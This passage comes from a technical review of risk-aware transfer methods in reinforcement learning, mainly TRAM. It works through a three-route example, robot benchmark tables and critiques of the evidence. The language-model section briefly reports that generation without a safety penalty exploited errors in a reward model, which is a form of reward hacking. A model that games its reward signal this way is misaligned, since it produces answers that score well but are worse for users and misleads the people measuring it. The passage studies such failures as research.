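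The state version clearly outperformed the reward version. In one test, a simulated car had to turn a corner without touching the edges of the road. The training cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 wide, and the target car was 0.2 wide. Only the state version made the turn, while the other methods hit the edge in nearly every episode. On HalfCheetah, the target robot had a disabled joint that had worked during training. The state version reached a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same planner without caution and 750 for the reward version. In a task with two balls in a robot hand, the reward version dropped them more often than the planner without caution did.

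These results favour telling the agent which states are dangerous over letting it infer danger from low returns. But in familiar environments, the state version did slightly worse than planning without caution. On the pole-balancing task with pole lengths of 1.5 or more, nearly all methods failed in every episode, and caution only delayed the failure. The reported rewards also overstate typical performance, because each comes from the best episode of an adaptation period, averaged over ten runs. The separate counts of catastrophes don't have this problem.

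Caution can also stop the agent from learning that a danger is absent. Suppose that in training the ledge crumbled half the time and the corridor was flooded one time in five. The worst half of the agent's predicted returns averages −4 on A, 2 on B and −2 on C, so it takes B. But the agent learns nothing about the ledge from trips on B. If the ledge is sound, an agent that knew this would score it at 6 and take it. A driver can learn about a car by driving it slowly, but there may be no equally safe way to test a ledge.

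The method needs practice environments that contain the danger, and the agent needs time to adapt in the target environment. The agent can learn during practice that wide cars hit kerbs and apply this to a car wider than any it has driven, but it has no basis for predicting a kind of catastrophe that never occurred during practice.

### Scoring fixed policies against a new hazard

Chehade and colleagues postpone more of the decision. Their method TRAM, which they first posted in 2024 under the name CAT and have since revised, leaves both the kind of risk and its weight open until deployment. The agent has a library of source policies trained for average return. It scores each source policy i and action a by

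Sᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − c ρ(dᵢ)

and takes the action with the highest score. Qᵢ is the source's value on the new task, which successor features can supply, dᵢ is its occupancy, and c is the weight on risk. The risk ρ can be any function of the occupancy, such as the log barrier on a hazard region or the divergence from a reference behaviour. The designer may also remove all sources whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. None of this changes the policies themselves.

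In the three-route example, suppose the library contains one source policy per route, ρ is the share of time spent in the named hazards, and c = 10. The table uses the average returns from training.

| Route | Average return | Score if only the corridor is a hazard | Score if the ledge is a hazard too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ledge) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C (corridor) | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With only the corridor on the list, the agent takes A, as it would without any penalty. The warning about the flood therefore matters only for an agent that would otherwise have taken C. With the ledge also on the list, the agent leaves the ledge and takes B once c exceeds 5, the same value at which the ledge limit made A and B equally good.

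The agent did not need to know how bad the flood was or how often people fall from the ledge, but someone had to list both the corridor and the ledge. If the ledge has crumbled and only the corridor is listed, the agent takes A and averages −2.

### A guarantee about reward

For exact values, Chehade and colleagues prove that the combined policy satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ { Qᵢ(s, a) − c (ρᵢ − ρ_min) }

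where ρᵢ is the risk of source i and ρ_min is the lowest risk in the library. The agent therefore gets at least the value of any source, minus a charge for that source's extra risk. With both hazards named, this gives at least 7 in the example, which is what Route B returns.

They also compare the combined policy with the best possible policy for average return on the new task. The loss is at most

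minᵢ Cᵢ + 2Lc

Here Cᵢ measures how much the rewards of source task i differ from those of the new task along the relevant paths, and L is the maximum rate at which the risk can change with the occupancy. The bound gets looser as c rises because a more cautious agent gives up more reward.

Both results limit the loss of reward but not the time the agent spends in the hazard, and Chehade and colleagues state that their bounds do not show that the agent meets a hard risk limit. This is because the agent can switch between sources at every step, while each ρᵢ describes a source that runs alone from the start.

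Suppose a robot walks through either a left or a right room and leaves by an upper or a lower door. The left room's upper door is dangerous. One source policy goes left and prefers lower doors, and the other goes right and prefers upper doors. Neither ever uses the dangerous door, so both have a risk of zero. The new task gives a reward of 3 for the left room, 3 for either upper door, and 0 for everything else. Each source policy alone would get 3. But going left and then following the second policy gives 6, so the robot goes left and leaves by the dangerous door. Raising c doesn't prevent this, because c multiplies a risk of zero.

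Chehade and colleagues provide a way to check for this. If ρ is convex, the risk of the combined policy is at most

Σᵢ ωᵢ ρᵢ + L ε

where the weights ωᵢ add up to 1 and ε is the total absolute difference between the combined policy's occupancy and the weighted mixture of the sources' occupancies. In the example, with all the weight on the first source, ε is 1 and L is 1/2. The bound is therefore 0.5, which is exactly the share of steps that the robot spends at the dangerous door. Measuring ε requires running the combined policy, though, and a designer who does that can measure the time in the hazard directly.

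Feng and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because its safety value starts from the current state and action. It counts one unsafe step in the plan to go left and then follow the second source, so a λ above 3 would keep the robot away from the door. TRAM saves computation by looking up one risk number per source, but that number does not account for what the source would do in places it does not normally visit.

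### Results on simulated robots

The first robot test used Reacher, with four source policies trained on different goals. Chehade and colleagues introduced a new goal and a barrier that the tip of the arm should not enter. In 100 trials, the tip entered the barrier 85% of the time with risk-neutral transfer and 26% of the time with TRAM at c = 5. A reduction this large is very unlikely to be chance. TRAM's arm ended slightly farther from the goal.

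In the second test, a small robot in Safety-Gymnasium had to reach a goal, and a circular barrier appeared only at deployment. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot hit the barrier at least once in 50.2% of episodes with risk-neutral transfer and 20.9% with TRAM. The variance-based method of Gimelfarb and colleagues reduced hits only modestly, as expected when the barrier has little effect on the variance of the return.

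TRAM compares less favourably with retraining in the appendix, which uses a different goal, so the numbers don't apply to the test above. Chehade and colleagues trained a constrained version of PPO directly on the new task for 750,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, with a target of at most 0.10 barrier hits per episode. TRAM had 39 source policies, none of them trained on this goal. Each method ran for 300 episodes, and the TRAM results are averages over three such evaluations. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the expected number of hits if the robot keeps trying until it has succeeded 100 times.

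| Method | Success | Share of episodes with a hit | Episodes with a hit per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 0.240 | 24 |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 0.360 | 57 |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 0.290 | 79 |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 0.086 | 84 |

PPO missed its safety target by a wide margin, but it did better than TRAM on both measures at the two intermediate settings. TRAM had fewer hits only at the highest setting, where it reached the goal in one episode out of ten. Its low hit count there is weak evidence of safety, because a robot that never moved might have had no hits. Chehade and colleagues conclude that neither method dominates the other, but this is true only because of the highest setting. In this test, retraining was the safer choice for an owner who needs the task completed.

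PPO's result comes from a single training run. PPO also had to be trained with the barrier in place, which is acceptable only in a simulator. TRAM needs no training, but it needs an estimate of each source's risk. In this test the risk was the probability of hitting the barrier, so each new barrier required new trial runs. At about 0.94 seconds per run, 50 runs of each of the 39 sources would take about half an hour in sequence, or less than a minute in parallel. If the risk depends only on occupancy, the designer can reuse stored occupancies instead of running new trials.

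The appendix also shows that c is hard to choose. The source values in this environment range from about 100 to 100,000, while the risk is a probability, so c has to be in the tens of thousands before it affects the choice of source. Raising c does not always make the robot safer. With a larger barrier, doubling c from 128,000 to 256,000 raised the share of episodes with a hit from 45.0% to 55.3% and lowered the success rate from 43% to 39%. Chehade and colleagues attribute such reversals to chance and to switching among sources with similar risks.

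In another test, with a smaller barrier and a log-barrier penalty, switching improved both success and safety. An agent that could change sources at every step reached the goal in 72% of episodes and had hits in 21.6%. The closest result with one source per episode was 46% success, with hits in 29.3% of episodes. Switching can also create danger, as the two-door example shows.

### A test on language models

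Chehade and colleagues also applied the scoring rule to text. The source policies were two 7-billion-parameter language models, Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B and Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B. A reward model, a network trained to rate answers, supplied the value. The risk was the KL divergence between a source's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and those of a reference model they considered safe. At each step, they used the rule to choose which source would produce the next token.

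The reward model gave the highest scores to answers produced without the penalty. But when GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, it more often chose those produced with the penalty. This suggests that the penalty kept the system from exploiting errors in the reward model.

The test provides little evidence about danger, because GPT-4 judged the general quality of the answers and no people checked its judgements. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for TRAM do not cover the penalty, which applies to single tokens rather than to the occupancy of whole conversations. They do not report the settings for generating and judging the answers, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

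### What the library has to contain

TRAM can only recombine what its sources have learned. Suppose the library contains only A and C, and both the ledge and the corridor are hazards. The scores at c = 10 are 6 and 2, so the agent takes the ledge, however dangerous it has become. A strict limit on risk would remove both sources and leave the agent with none to use. Chehade and colleagues identify the library's coverage as the main limitation of their method.

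Chehade and colleagues argue that risk-neutral training gives the best coverage, because cautious training makes the source policies behave alike. In a small grid world, their agent with risk-neutral sources used a high-reward path when it was safe and avoided it when it wasn't, while the agent with variance-averse sources was cautious in both cases. They also prove that a risk-neutral library is at least as good as any cautious one in the worst case over possible risks. But the proof assumes that mixtures of the risk-neutral sources can reproduce every occupancy that mixtures of the cautious sources can, and they concede that risk-neutral training does not ensure this.

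The three routes are a counterexample, because risk-neutral training on their rewards produces only Route A, however often the designer repeats it, while training with variance penalties of 0, 0.03 and 0.10 produces Routes A, B and C respectively. A risk-neutral library can get variety only from different source tasks, but a designer with only one task can get it by training with different levels of caution.

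There is little independent evidence on any of these methods. Chehade and colleagues ran all the comparisons for TRAM, and they tested a simplified version of Feng and colleagues' method. The agent using this version largely stopped doing the task in the Safety-Gymnasium test, whereas the original method generally had the fewest failures in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Chehade and colleagues have not released their code, and their main results have no error bars across training runs.

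### Training for many limits in advance

A middle course is to train one policy for a range of cost limits. The policy receives the limit as an input along with the state, and the designer varies the limit during training. At deployment, the operator sets the limit and the policy adjusts without further learning. Chehade and colleagues cite two examples from 2023, *Constraint-conditioned policy optimization for versatile safe reinforcement learning* by Yao and colleagues and *Constrained decision transformer for offline safe reinforcement learning* by Liu and colleagues.

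In the three-route example, the input could be τ, the largest share of time the agent may spend on the ledge. For τ between 0 and 0.2, the best policy takes route A in a fraction 5τ of episodes and route B in the rest, for an average return of 7 + 5τ. If the operator lowers τ from 0.1 to 0.05 after a report of loose rock, the agent crosses the ledge in a quarter of episodes instead of half. The agent was trained on this behaviour as a whole, so there is no gap between the risk of separate sources and the risk of their combination. It is also cautious from the first step if the operator starts with a low limit.

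The designer still has to name the hazard before training. A policy with a ledge limit has no input for a flooded corridor, and with Route B closed, a lower ledge limit would send the agent into the water more often. The designer could add a limit for the corridor, but each additional region multiplies the combinations of limits to practise. The methods differ in which decisions they leave until deployment:

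| Approach | Settled in training | Open until deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained for variance or CVaR | kind and strength of caution | nothing |
| Risk-aware successor features | variance as the kind of risk | rewards, strength of caution |
| Cautious adaptation | predictions of movement and catastrophe | strength of caution; the predictions keep improving |
| Policy with a cost limit as input | which hazard counts | how much exposure to allow |
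| Constrained transfer (Feng and colleagues) | features that describe rewards and hazards | rewards, hazards, required safe time |
| TRAM | source policies | rewards, kind of risk, hazards, weight on risk |

A designer can combine early and late choices, for example by starting the agent with a policy trained for CVaR and switching to scored source policies when someone reports a hazard. In the three-route example, the agent would take route C and earn a return of 6 if the ledge crumbled unnoticed. After a report that the corridor had flooded, it would switch to A, or to B if the ledge had also been reported. It would still earn −14 on every trip between the flood and the report.
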